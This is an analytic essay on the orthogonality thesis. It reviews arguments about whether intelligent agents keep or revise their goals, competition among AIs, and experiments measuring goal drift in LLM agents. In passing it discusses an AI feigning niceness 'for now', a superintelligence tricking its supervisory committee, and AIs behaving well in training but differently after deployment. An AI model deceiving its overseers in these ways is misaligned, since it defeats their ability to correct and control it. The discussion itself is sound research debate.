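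Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is even more basic than survival for software. A program that can copy itself, swap memories and download skills has little reason to preserve any particular copy. A paperclip maximiser could willingly delete itself if its replacement had the same goal and was better at making paperclips.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action an agent takes can also rewrite its goal. They proved that the agent will leave its goal essentially unchanged if it foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges the future by its current goal.

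The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can make 10 a day for 100 days. It could instead make 50 staples a day. If it keeps its goal, it will make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches to wanting staples after the first day, it will make 10 paperclips and 4,950 staples. Judged by its present goal, keeping wins by 1,000 to 10. But if the agent counts whatever it will want on each day, switching wins by 4,960 to 1,000. In symbols, the two agents maximise different sums:

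Σ V₀(sₜ)  or  Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day t, V₀ is the agent's goal today and Vₜ is its goal on day t. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a command instead of a move lets it replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies perfectly. An agent that maximises the sum with Vₜ has a strong reason to type the command.

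### Whether reason requires it

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent must protect its goal to be instrumentally rational. They argue that the agent has not failed at anything before it abandons the goal, and that afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it need not pursue it. The agent therefore never neglects a necessary means to a goal that it has.

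A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without the desire. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. According to the critic, Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep that desire to get one.

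The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to *be* blue. In the online discussion of the paper, Southan answered that an agent could foresee that the wall would stay unpainted and regard this as irrelevant, since the agent would no longer have the goal by then. Such an agent is possible, but it cares about its goal differently from Gandhi, who thinks murders would still matter even if he stopped minding them. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, and that AIs might turn out to care about things as Gandhi does. The disagreement is over whether rationality alone guarantees this.

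Goal revision in general minds probably doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, as the two conditions in Everitt and colleagues' proof suggest. Some possible minds would protect their goals and others would give them up, depending on how they were built. This weakens the claim that every intelligent agent will protect its goals, but it gives no reason to expect intelligent agents to abandon them.

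Geraschenko raised a different doubt in the comments on Arbital, arguing that Gandhi's reasoning shows that an agent will *try* to preserve its goals, but not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. For example, an agent that protected its circular preferences would keep losing money in circular trades.

Yudkowsky's evidence on this point comes from research on "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals. These designs let the programmer choose any goal, but as of early 2017 they needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. A function like 2^(2^n), for example, grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6. So the designs suggest that an agent could keep any goal in principle, but not that it could do so with a feasible amount of computing.

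### Bostrom's reasons for changing a final goal

Even an agent that judges the future by its present goals may sometimes decide to change them. Bostrom lists four kinds of reason.

One is *social signalling*. Suppose two AIs want to trade steel for electricity, and each can read the other's code. If either would cheat whenever it benefited from doing so, the other will see this and refuse to trade. An AI could get the deal by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting its partner check that it had done so.

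Others may also have *social preferences* about what an agent wants and may reward or punish it accordingly, as with the captured paperclip maximiser that gave up its goal in exchange for a huge heap of paperclips. Häggström adds in a footnote that his example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice developed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. So whether a threat can change an agent's goal may depend on how the agent makes decisions.

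An agent may have preferences about its own goals, as when someone wants to become more compassionate. Bostrom's prospective parent may also have such preferences.

The last reason is *storage costs*. Suppose part of an agent's goal covers what to do with paperclips it finds in another galaxy. If storing and consulting that part uses more resources than the part is ever likely to be worth, the agent should delete it.

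Bostrom mentions in passing that an agent may have to restate its goal after a change of ontology, and that people sometimes revise their goals to make them more consistent. He also mentions evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses whatever action would be the best news. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and that its choices are evidence of theirs. It might then become altruistic towards them, because this would be a sign that they had become altruistic towards it. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by simply acting as if it were altruistic.

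In most of these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has. The same reasoning that normally leads Gandhi to keep his goal leads him to change it when the circumstances are unusual enough. Goertzel describes something quite different, a mind that outgrows its old goals as it learns more about the world. Bostrom's list therefore shows that intelligent agents need not have permanent goals, but it doesn't support the view that intelligence itself makes agents lose their goals.

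### Changes that nobody chooses

An argument about what an agent would choose applies only to changes that the agent foresees and can prevent. Gandhi, for example, can refuse a pill that somebody offers him, but not one that somebody has secretly dissolved in his tea.

Everitt and colleagues' model leaves out most of the other changes. The agent's goal on the next step depends only on its own action, so nobody else can alter it. Their definition of self-modification includes a Mars rover damaging its own computer by running into a rock. But although a real rover might not see the rock, an agent that met their conditions would foresee the damage.

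Training can also change an agent's goals without its consent. Developers adjust a system from outside, and early on it may not be able to understand what they are doing or resist it. Similarly, a toddler who loves toy trains can't make sure of still loving them at thirty. A mind might therefore change its goals many times while it is too simple to protect them, then keep whichever ones it has when it becomes able to. This would support both the critics' account of how minds develop and Bostrom's account of what they do afterwards.

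Goals may also drift through a series of small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took Everitt and colleagues' model and dropped the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. Their agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. It also discounts the future, so a benefit one step later counts for only a fraction γ of what it would count for now. If the agent can rewrite itself, the value it may have lost by step t, judged by its original goal, is at worst

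min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most the agent can lose, which is 10 if ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The worst-case loss starts at 0.01, doubles about every seven steps and reaches 10 at step 67. The loss grows because the agent gives little weight to losses in the distant future. If a rewrite will make it lose everything 66 steps from now, the agent counts that today as a loss of just under 0.01, which is within its margin of error.

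Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. An agent that always chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong picture of the world, or starts with a slightly wrong goal, loses a limited amount that doesn't grow over time. The agent won't make any change that looks bad to it, so its errors don't compound. With the same numbers, a slightly wrong goal costs at most 0.2 out of 10.

These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents may do much better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* points out that becoming more rational would help an agent with almost any goal, so an imperfect agent might also repair itself. But it would have to choose the repairs with the same faulty judgement. The result shows that an agent could lose a goal it has a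 strong reason to keep, but not that goals will drift.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper on whether AIs would seek power, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. This distinction is also useful for asking whether agents would keep their goals. An agent with several final goals might let one of them change if protecting it meant sacrificing the rest.

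### Incompleteness and Convergence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent AIs that humans could build. The process that produces such an AI, perhaps directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might never reach some kinds of goal. He calls the claim that whole categories of goals are out of reach in this way *Incompleteness*. The stronger rival claim, *Convergence*, is that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human motives.

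Either claim would contradict the thesis as applied to AIs we could build. Armstrong focuses mostly on Convergence because people argue for it more often.

He thinks Convergence owes much of its appeal to its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a weak argument, because Müller and Cannon could answer that a chess computer doesn't have the kind of intelligence they mean.

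His main argument starts from a builder who has goal G and can make a superintelligence. The builder would want it to share G, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Convergence implies that, for the vast majority of goals, every such builder would fail, even those who knew the danger and did all they could to avoid it. A self-improving AI would also fail to preserve its goal, however hard it tried. For instance, builders with immoral goals would do everything possible to make an AI that didn't care about morality, and it would come to care anyway.

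An agent may want to preserve a goal without knowing how. Founders of charities and religious orders have often tried hard to bind their successors to a purpose, with mixed results. But Convergence requires every such attempt to fail, so mixed results would be enough for Armstrong's argument.

He also asks why failed attempts should all produce the same goals. If builders try to give AIs goal G and fail, accidents and bad programming might leave the AIs with a much wider range of goals than anyone intended. This is a serious problem for using goal revision to support Convergence, because revision without a common direction would make minds' goals more varied.

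Armstrong's arguments against Incompleteness are weaker. He suggests several ways to extend the range of goals that human-level AIs could have. Builders could start from any motive a human has ever had and push it further with rewards or social pressure. They could flip a few bits in an AI's code and then use evolution to restore its lost intelligence, which would probably undo some but not all of the change. They could make an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans. An AI that obeyed orders under threat might adopt those orders as its own goals, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors.

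Nearly all of these methods depend on goal revision. Making an AI's goals easier to change makes it easier to arrive at an unusual goal, but may make that goal harder to keep. Armstrong's builders would need goals that were easy to change during construction and hard to change afterwards. That may well be possible, but his argument doesn't show how to do it.

He also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence and hold it to G. He concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick or seduce any such committee. He concludes that, for AIs that humans could build, the arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it.

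### A toy model of revision

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how far goal revision could go without refuting the possibility thesis. Imagine 1,000 minds, each with a fixed final goal in the sense that it will pursue that goal until something changes it. Each mind goes through 60 upgrades that make it more intelligent. At every upgrade, it has a 5 per cent chance of revising its goal, whatever happens to the others. The number that should still have their original goals at the end is

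1,000 × 0.95^60 ≈ 46

About 954 minds have revised their goals, so Weinbaum and Veitas would be right that most minds have fluid identities. But 46 have become extremely intelligent and still have their original goals.

The odds can be far worse than this. Suppose the chance of revision rises by one percentage point at each upgrade, from 5 per cent at the first to 64 per cent at the last. Each mind then has about one chance in a trillion of keeping its goal throughout. A given mind would almost certainly revise its goal, but keeping it would still be possible. To rule out a goal, critics would have to show that it had no chance of arising or of lasting, in any design and by any route.

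If intelligence instead makes minds better at guarding their goals, the chance of revision should fall. Suppose it starts at 5 per cent and halves with each upgrade. After many upgrades, about 903 of the 1,000 minds will still have their original goals, and further upgrades will make almost no difference.

A mind can also have a goal without having kept it all along. Suppose there are ten possible goals, 100 minds start with each, and every revision picks one of the ten at random. After 60 upgrades there would still be about 100 paperclip-makers, though few would have wanted paperclips the whole time. Brilliant paperclip-makers would remain common even if every mind revised its goal many times.

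The result changes if some goals are easier to keep than others. Suppose 500 minds start out kind, with a 1 per cent chance of revision at each upgrade, and 500 start out wanting paperclips, with a 5 per cent chance. After 60 upgrades, about 274 of the kind minds and 23 of the paperclip-makers will be unrevised. Among minds that have kept their goals, the more intelligent ones are now more likely to be kind, as Goertzel hopes. But the model works equally well with the two rates swapped, which is closer to what Christiano feared. We can't infer which goals last longer from the fact that minds revise their goals.

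It also matters whether the minds revise their goals independently. If all 1,000 are copies of one system and always change together, the average number that keep the original goal is still 46, but there is about a 95 per cent chance that none will keep it and a 5 per cent chance that all will. AIs that share a design and a training history may be more like these copies than like 1,000 separate minds, so having many of them would protect less against an unlucky result, or do less to ensure variety, than it seems.

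Finally, suppose that 10 of the original 1,000 minds have a design that never revises its goal, while the other 990 have the usual 5 per cent chance of revising theirs at each upgrade. After 60 upgrades, about 56 minds will still have their original goals, most of them lucky ordinary minds. After 200 upgrades, all the ordinary minds will almost certainly have revised their goals, leaving only the 10. A rare design could account for nearly all the minds that keep their goals for a long time, provided that its rivals let it survive that long.

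## Which kind of mind competition would favour

The 1,000 minds in that model did not interact, and revising a goal neither helped nor hurt them. Real AI systems might have to compete for computers, electricity and money. If keeping a goal takes effort, a mind that makes that effort could lose to one that doesn't. Several writers therefore make a likelihood claim, that brilliant minds with fixed and peculiar goals may be possible but competition would make them rare.

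### Successors unlike their makers

Goertzel imagines two powerful AIs, A and B, that each design a successor. A can build anything it can think of, but B will only build something that counts as a continuation of itself. B has fewer designs to choose from, so A should be able to build the stronger successor. Goertzel thinks an AI that insists on giving its successor the same goal has a similar handicap. In a struggle for power, he expects the winners to be systems that don't care about preserving their identity or goals and only want their successors to be as powerful as possible.

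A's best design must be at least as strong as B's, because A could build everything that B could. But it is stronger only if B has to reject the best designs. If strong orthogonality is true, some design that shares B's goal is about as strong as the best, and B can build that one. So this part of Goertzel's argument assumes that strong orthogonality is false and can't be evidence against it.

B might still be at a disadvantage because it has to find a successor with the right goal and check that the successor has that goal, while A can skip the check. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) similarly suggests that agents that don't mind what their "mind children" value save the resources that other agents use to prevent their values from drifting.

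Winning may be worth nothing to A by its own standards. If A wants paperclips and its more powerful successor wants staples, the successor will make staples. Agents that foresee this have a reason to protect their goals, so perhaps few of them would behave like A. But competition could favour behaving like A even if the choice is a bad one. If a few agents did so through carelessness or a design fault, and their descendants carried on in the same way, those descendants could end up with most of the resources.

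These descendants would also have something very like a permanent goal. If each AI in a line builds the most powerful successor it can, the line keeps pursuing power even after it has given up on paperclips and staples. The winners in Goertzel's argument might therefore be fixed-goal agents whose goal is easy to hand down, since almost any strong successor would satisfy it.

Goertzel doubts that simple competition among powerful AIs is very likely. He thinks superintelligences might merge into a single distributed network, or have such abundant resources that their motives change in ways we can't foresee. He discusses competition partly to answer Omohundro, who had argued that AIs competing for resources would protect themselves and their goals. Goertzel replies that such AIs might be among the weaker competitors. He doesn't hope for such competition either, since he finds natural selection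 "extremely cruel and wasteful" by human standards.

### An AI that forgets its paperclips

A year earlier, Berglas (2014) made a more sweeping argument in a blog post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He claims that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist. An apple tree produces juicy apples because people look after trees that do, and an AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise switch it off. Once people lose control of AIs, the paperclips serve no purpose.

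Berglas imagines several superintelligent paperclip-makers, one of which loses its goal through a programming error. Because it no longer wastes resources on paperclips, it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually replaces them. He compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it will never stand up again by itself.

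The claim that everything wants to exist confuses what a thing wants with what has kept it around. A commenter pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue had no goal of existing in the ordinary sense, and that someone could build an AI to do a task and then shut itself down. Natural selection produced humans, yet many of them use contraception. It gave them desires for sex and company, which usually led to children in the past, rather than a single overriding wish to have descendants.

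The story about the forgetful AI doesn't need that claim, and it is a reasonable argument about what competition might do to goals. But it assumes the forgetful AI has time to take over. Natural selection works through many rounds of copying and elimination, and a superintelligence that people build in one go won't have been through any of them. Another commenter replied that an AI might speed up the process by sending out slightly different copies of itself, or by testing the variants in simulations first.

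The story also assumes that the other AIs do nothing. A paperclip-maker can work out that rivals with different goals will mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to destroy them while they are new and weak. It also has a reason to guard against errors in its own code.

Some commenters thought that an AI's values might drift only until it happened to acquire values that made it guard against further drift. Others replied that survival might require constant adaptation, so a mind with precise, permanent values would not last. Berglas thought that the drift would end only at the goal of existing, and compared it to a pencil that can only come to rest lying down. But a drifting mind might be able to settle on many different goals, and one of them could be making paperclips, if the mind guarded that goal against change.

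### Paperclips can wait

One of Berglas's commenters doubted that a paperclip-maker could keep up with an AI that only wanted power, because the paperclip-maker would have to divide its efforts between growing and making paperclips. The usual reply is that it could grow first and make paperclips later. In Arbital's version, the paperclip-maker can do scientific research or pretend to be nice "for now" whenever this will eventually lead to more paperclips.

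Carlsmith discusses a general form of this reply, which Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is competing with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and each can copy anything that works for the other. They gather the same resources and fight the same battles, and behave differently only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy beings. Competition would then favour neither, because selection acts on behaviour and not directly on final goals.

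Whether an agent can wait depends on how steeply it discounts the future, as well as on its goal. A commenter on Berglas's post imagined a paperclip-maker that values one paperclip today as much as two in 100 years, and a power-seeking rival that values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. The paperclip-maker discounts the future by about 0.7 per cent a year, and the rival by half every day. The commenter expected the paperclip-maker to win if neither had a head start.

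The same point applies when developers select AI systems through training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, several very different motives would lead to behaviour that training rewards. An AI might want the reward itself, for instance, or it might behave well to achieve some almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that AIs that behave almost identically in training could behave very differently after deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which is what most interests critics of orthogonality.

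Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is a "locust-like" agent, which only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning everything in a galaxy would get an agent to the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would be reluctant to do this, because it would have nothing left to make into paperclips, but the locusts would not hesitate. The paperclip maximiser could agree with a utilitarian that neither would burn galaxies, but it could not make such a deal with the locusts, because they like burning things. The size of the locusts' advantage depends partly on the physics of space travel and on whether it is easier to attack or defend a galaxy.

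Most of Carlsmith's other examples are disadvantages for kind agents, which might refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or reject a winning strategy because it would cause suffering. These wouldn't slow down a paperclip-maker. Its main problems would be the effort of preventing value drift and rivals willing to burn resources it wanted to use.

### Selection for intelligence itself

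*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published online in April 2026, makes a more modest argument than Berglas does. It accepts that brilliant paperclip-makers are possible, that an AI could understand human morality perfectly and ignore it, and that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. It denies only that a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving should be expected to remain devoted to a trivial goal that it picked up in training. According to the essay, a mind in a competitive world would find this devotion expensive. It would have to:

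- learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep a coherent idea of what a paperclip is through large changes in its ontology;
- go on wanting paperclips for their own sake after discovering that it only wants them by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
- defend itself against rivals that pursue general power more directly.

Some of these demands don't come from wanting paperclips, since any serious competitor has to learn about the world and defend itself. Discovering that a goal is accidental may not be a disadvantage either. One commenter already knew that their own values were an accident of evolution and still cared about them. An AI could likewise notice where its goal came from and not mind. That would avoid the contradiction the essay describes, in which an AI is clever enough to conquer the world but never notices the origin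 of its goal.

Translating the goal after a change of ontology takes work, but an agent that puts off making paperclips can put off much of this work too. It could keep a box of paperclips and a detailed description of how people used them, and decide what to do about tiny loops and charged plates after it had won. Resisting useful changes, the handicap Goertzel described, could set the agent back more, and might do so again with every new successor.

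The essay concedes that an AI can be good at science without valuing it for its own sake. It argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives stay coherent under reflection, changes of ontology and unexpected events. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't show that an AI with a fixed goal would do worse on this test than one that valued intelligence.

The essay's positive case draws on Nick Land, whose "diagonal" view Taylor rejected. Land thinks that intelligence pushes all minds' values in one direction, because things that begin as means, such as survival, resources and strategy, turn into ends. This does happen to some extent. Animals that enjoyed food were more likely to survive, and people now cross a city for a good dinner even when they are in no danger of starving. The essay goes further and argues that selection should ultimately favour minds that value intelligence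 for its own sake, since intelligence improves every other means.

The essay cites rockets, abstract mathematics and the Large Hadron Collider as evidence. A drive to explore the next valley has led humans to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The essay concludes that goals broaden as minds become more capable. But it also notes that humans invented birth control and built monasteries. If intelligence lets minds escape the pressures that shaped them, it is harder to argue that those pressures will determine what very intelligent minds value.

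Critics in the comments also objected that the essay argues against a claim hardly anyone makes. One argued that strong orthogonality concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch in a universe without competitors, and that it was never supposed to mean competition would produce every goal equally often, which is obviously false. The critic is right that the essay's main claim is about likelihood, despite its title. But the difficulties it lists still bear on strong orthogonality. If trivial goals are especially hard to keep, they fail the test that Yudkowsky accepted, even for an agent with no rivals.

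Other commenters questioned whether competition favours intelligence at all. One observed that ants are enormously successful because they are well suited to their environment. AIs could copy themselves quickly using almost no resources and adopt one another's useful tricks, so vast numbers of simple ones might defeat a few brilliant ones. Thinking also uses energy, and selection tends to remove intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. One reply was that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

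Carlsmith leans towards thinking that successful locusts would need to be intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. But he allows that something much simpler might spread like a blight. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in the water but lose to it on land.

### How large a cost would matter

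An invented example shows how much depends on the size of the disadvantage. Imagine a large population of AIs in which 99 per cent have fixed goals and 1 per cent revise theirs. Each generation, the fixed-goal agents leave 1 per cent fewer successors than the others, and all successors are of the same type as their makers. The ratio of fixed-goal agents to revisers starts at 99 to 1, so after *n* generations it is

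99 × 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 1 after about 457 generations, when the two types are equally common. But after 50 generations, about 98.4 per cent of the population still have fixed goals. Other disadvantages give very different results:

| Disadvantage per generation | Fixed-goal share after 50 generations | Generations until the share falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | Never |
| 0.1% | 98.9% | About 4,593 |
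| 1% | 98.4% | About 457 |
| 5% | 88.4% | About 90 |

If a generation lasts an hour, 457 generations take 19 days, but they take more than four centuries if a generation lasts a year, as it would if developers released one new model a year. So even someone who knew the exact disadvantage couldn't tell whether it mattered without knowing how many rounds of competition there would be.

The result also depends on how accurately agents copy their goals. Suppose fixed-goal agents have no competitive disadvantage, but copying errors turn 1 per cent of their successors into revisers each generation. The fixed-goal share then falls to half after only 68 generations. A small error rate can therefore matter much more than a competitive disadvantage of the same size, because errors produce new revisers even when there are very few at first.

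Errors can also turn revisers into fixed-goal agents, as the commenters who expected drift to end itself suggested. Suppose fixed-goal agents copy their goals perfectly and have the original 1 per cent disadvantage, but 2 per cent of the revisers' successors settle permanently on some goal each generation. Fixed-goal agents will then take over almost completely. If only 0.1 per cent of the revisers' successors settle each generation, fixed-goal agents will eventually level off at about 10 per cent of the population. Their goals might not be the ones the population started with.

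AIs may not have to rely on random errors for variety. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) considers Darwinian evolution in AI alongside Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on traits they acquired during their lives, and evolution that the agents direct themselves. An agent that directed its own evolution might copy its goal very carefully or rewrite it completely, so we can't assume that AIs would have mutation rates like those of animals.

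Goertzel, Berglas and the 2026 essay don't estimate how much a fixed goal would disadvantage a mind, how many rounds of competition there would be, or how accurate copying would be. Their arguments give some reason to expect a disadvantage, but they don't show that it would be large enough, or that competition would last long enough, for minds that revise their goals to take over.

### Winning once

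A fixed-goal agent might not need to stay ahead for hundreds of generations. If it became a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals, it could end the competition before most of its rivals' advantages took effect.

Suppose that in the original example, with its 1 per cent disadvantage, there is also a 1 per cent chance each generation that one agent will win permanently. The chance that the competition will last 457 generations is then about 1 per cent. If every agent is equally likely to win, the winner will have a fixed goal about 95 per cent of the time, because the competition will usually end before revisers would have taken over.

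The 2026 essay treats this as its opponents' strongest argument. It replies that a singleton would still need intelligence after defeating everyone else, because it would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict. But it could do all this without valuing intelligence for its own sake. A singleton that wanted paperclips would have strong reasons to stay intelligent for as long as anything could threaten its paperclips.

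One commenter suggested that staying a singleton might not be very hard, since the largest coherent organisations seem to control a growing share of the Earth's resources. The essay's author replied that Rome and the British Empire had each dominated a smaller world, but neither had escaped the pressure to adapt. The British Empire was highly inventive for a time but still broke up. These examples show that domination is hard to maintain, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that could copy itself, would never die of old age and had no rivals outside its borders.

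Berglas thought that competition would continue inside a singleton. For example, if one part wrote a better theorem prover, the other parts would adopt it and the old one would disappear. Parts that improved themselves might then dominate the rest. But a singleton can replace its theorem prover without changing its goal. The competition threatens that goal only if parts can spread without being useful to the whole, as Christiano feared some mental processes might.

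Carlsmith is unsure whether anyone could suppress competition completely. It would take great foresight, and selection can happen at many levels at once, including within an agent. But if someone succeeded, the resulting singleton could preserve a kind goal as easily as a trivial one. Its goal would last because there was no competition, not because competition favoured it.

### Whether goals would converge or become kind

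Competing minds might revise their goals, all come to want the same thing, or become kind to humans. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one may not support the others, though people sometimes infer the second or third from the first.

Goertzel's argument supports only the prediction that goals would change. In his scenario, the winning minds build the most powerful successors they can. Those successors could have any goals compatible with being powerful, so goals could differ greatly from one generation to the next.

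Berglas and the 2026 essay also predict that goals would converge, but Berglas expects minds to value existence, while the essay predicts they would value intelligence. Carlsmith's locusts value growth and consumption. These goals overlap, but they could lead to different choices. For instance, a mind that valued intelligence might spend its last resources on a beautiful theorem, where one that valued existence would spend them on repairs. Even minds that all valued intelligence might not be very similar, because, as one of the essay's critics pointed out, a mind could become more intelligent in endless directions.

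Selection can also favour variety. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models natural selection in populations of humans and AIs that affect one another, to study when AIs would evolve to behave in ways that benefit people. In the model, selection can favour a mixture of aligned behaviour, which benefits humans, and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

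Suppose, for example, that good and bad years for helping humans alternate. In good years, AIs that help triple in number and AIs that serve themselves halve. In bad years, the reverse happens. A lineage in which every AI always helps will triple one year and halve the next, so it will be about 7.6 times as large after ten years. A lineage in which half the AIs help and half serve themselves every year will grow by 75 per cent a year and be about 270 times as large after ten years. These figures are invented, but they show why selection might not settle on one way of behaving, let alone on one final goal.

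The prediction that minds would become kind has the least support. The 2026 essay denies that its argument implies any love for humans. Berglas thinks that AIs might find a reputation for honesty useful, but he sees little reason for them to be altruistic. They wouldn't need to raise children, for example, so selection would not give them parental love.

Heylighen is more optimistic because he thinks people will shape AIs by choosing the ones they find useful. He argues that animals want to dominate others because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas AIs have to please their users. If anything, he expects AIs to be too submissive. The title of a 2026 article by Boudry draws a similar contrast between "domesticated" and "feral" AI.

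This is a good reason not to assume that AIs will be like wild animals. But an AI could please its users to get something else, so selecting AIs that please people is not the same as selecting AIs that care about them. Heylighen's argument also depends on people continuing to select the AIs. Berglas agrees that people shape the AIs they control, much as they breed fast horses and fat pigs, but he expects this to end when people lose control.

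For now, people still do most of the selection that shapes AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Training mostly works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system so that it scores better on an objective developers have chosen. But the report warns that selection pressures could become stronger as AI agents interact with other adapting agents, especially if they need to cooperate or compete.

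Carlsmith thinks completely unconstrained competition could be very bad, because it might wear away pleasure, leisure and concern for the weak whenever these got in the way of power. He doesn't rule out a better result, since consciousness might be part of intelligence, and a world of competing minds might at least be varied. But he believes the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least from agents like the locusts. He finds such control frightening too, because anyone powerful enough to prevent dangerous competitors from arising could also become a tyrant or stop the world from learning and growing.

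## What present AI systems and their developers show

Nobody can watch superintelligences compete, but AI companies already compete with one another, and researchers have measured how well some of their systems keep to goals. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues that selection favours minds that value intelligence, lists findings that would count against it:

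- increasingly capable models perfectly preserve the goals of their training through major changes of ontology;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options;
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments;
- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs;
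- a singleton locks in a trivial goal before selection can act.

The experiments below provide some evidence about self-modification, reflection and narrow goals. However, there is no singleton to observe, and none of the experiments puts a model through anything like the discovery of quantum physics. Their results also depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a goal, which could be an instruction, a pattern in a model's choices or a score.

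### Instructions that wear off

An AI agent is typically a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It usually gets its goal from a *system prompt*, standing instructions at the start of the text it works from. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers scored *goal drift* from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal than it did without this pressure.

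When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A prompt with stronger wording, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift, especially in those two models. The more capable models' drift therefore depended more on how strongly the prompt stated the goal.

Another version of the experiment tested the 2026 essay's prediction that a means could turn into an end. The agent had to pursue profits first so that it could cut emissions later, then switch at the right time. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold, but its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with 64 steps of profit-seeking.

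To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single fragment of text. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these messages. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their recent behaviour, even when it was gibberish. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, the agents were repeating themselves without reconsidering their goals, rather than outgrowing those goals as Goertzel's child does.

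Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models and a more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and gave its records to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned in writing before they acted resisted the drift better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

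This is weak evidence against the essay's view of reflection, because extra reasoning mostly helped models keep the goal they had been given. But they were reasoning about what their instructions required, and nobody asked them to consider whether profit was worth pursuing. One result from a simulated emergency room points the other way. The prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted from that instruction when it reasoned before acting, but resisted the pressure when it didn't. Each experiment in this setting had only five runs, so the difference may have been chance.

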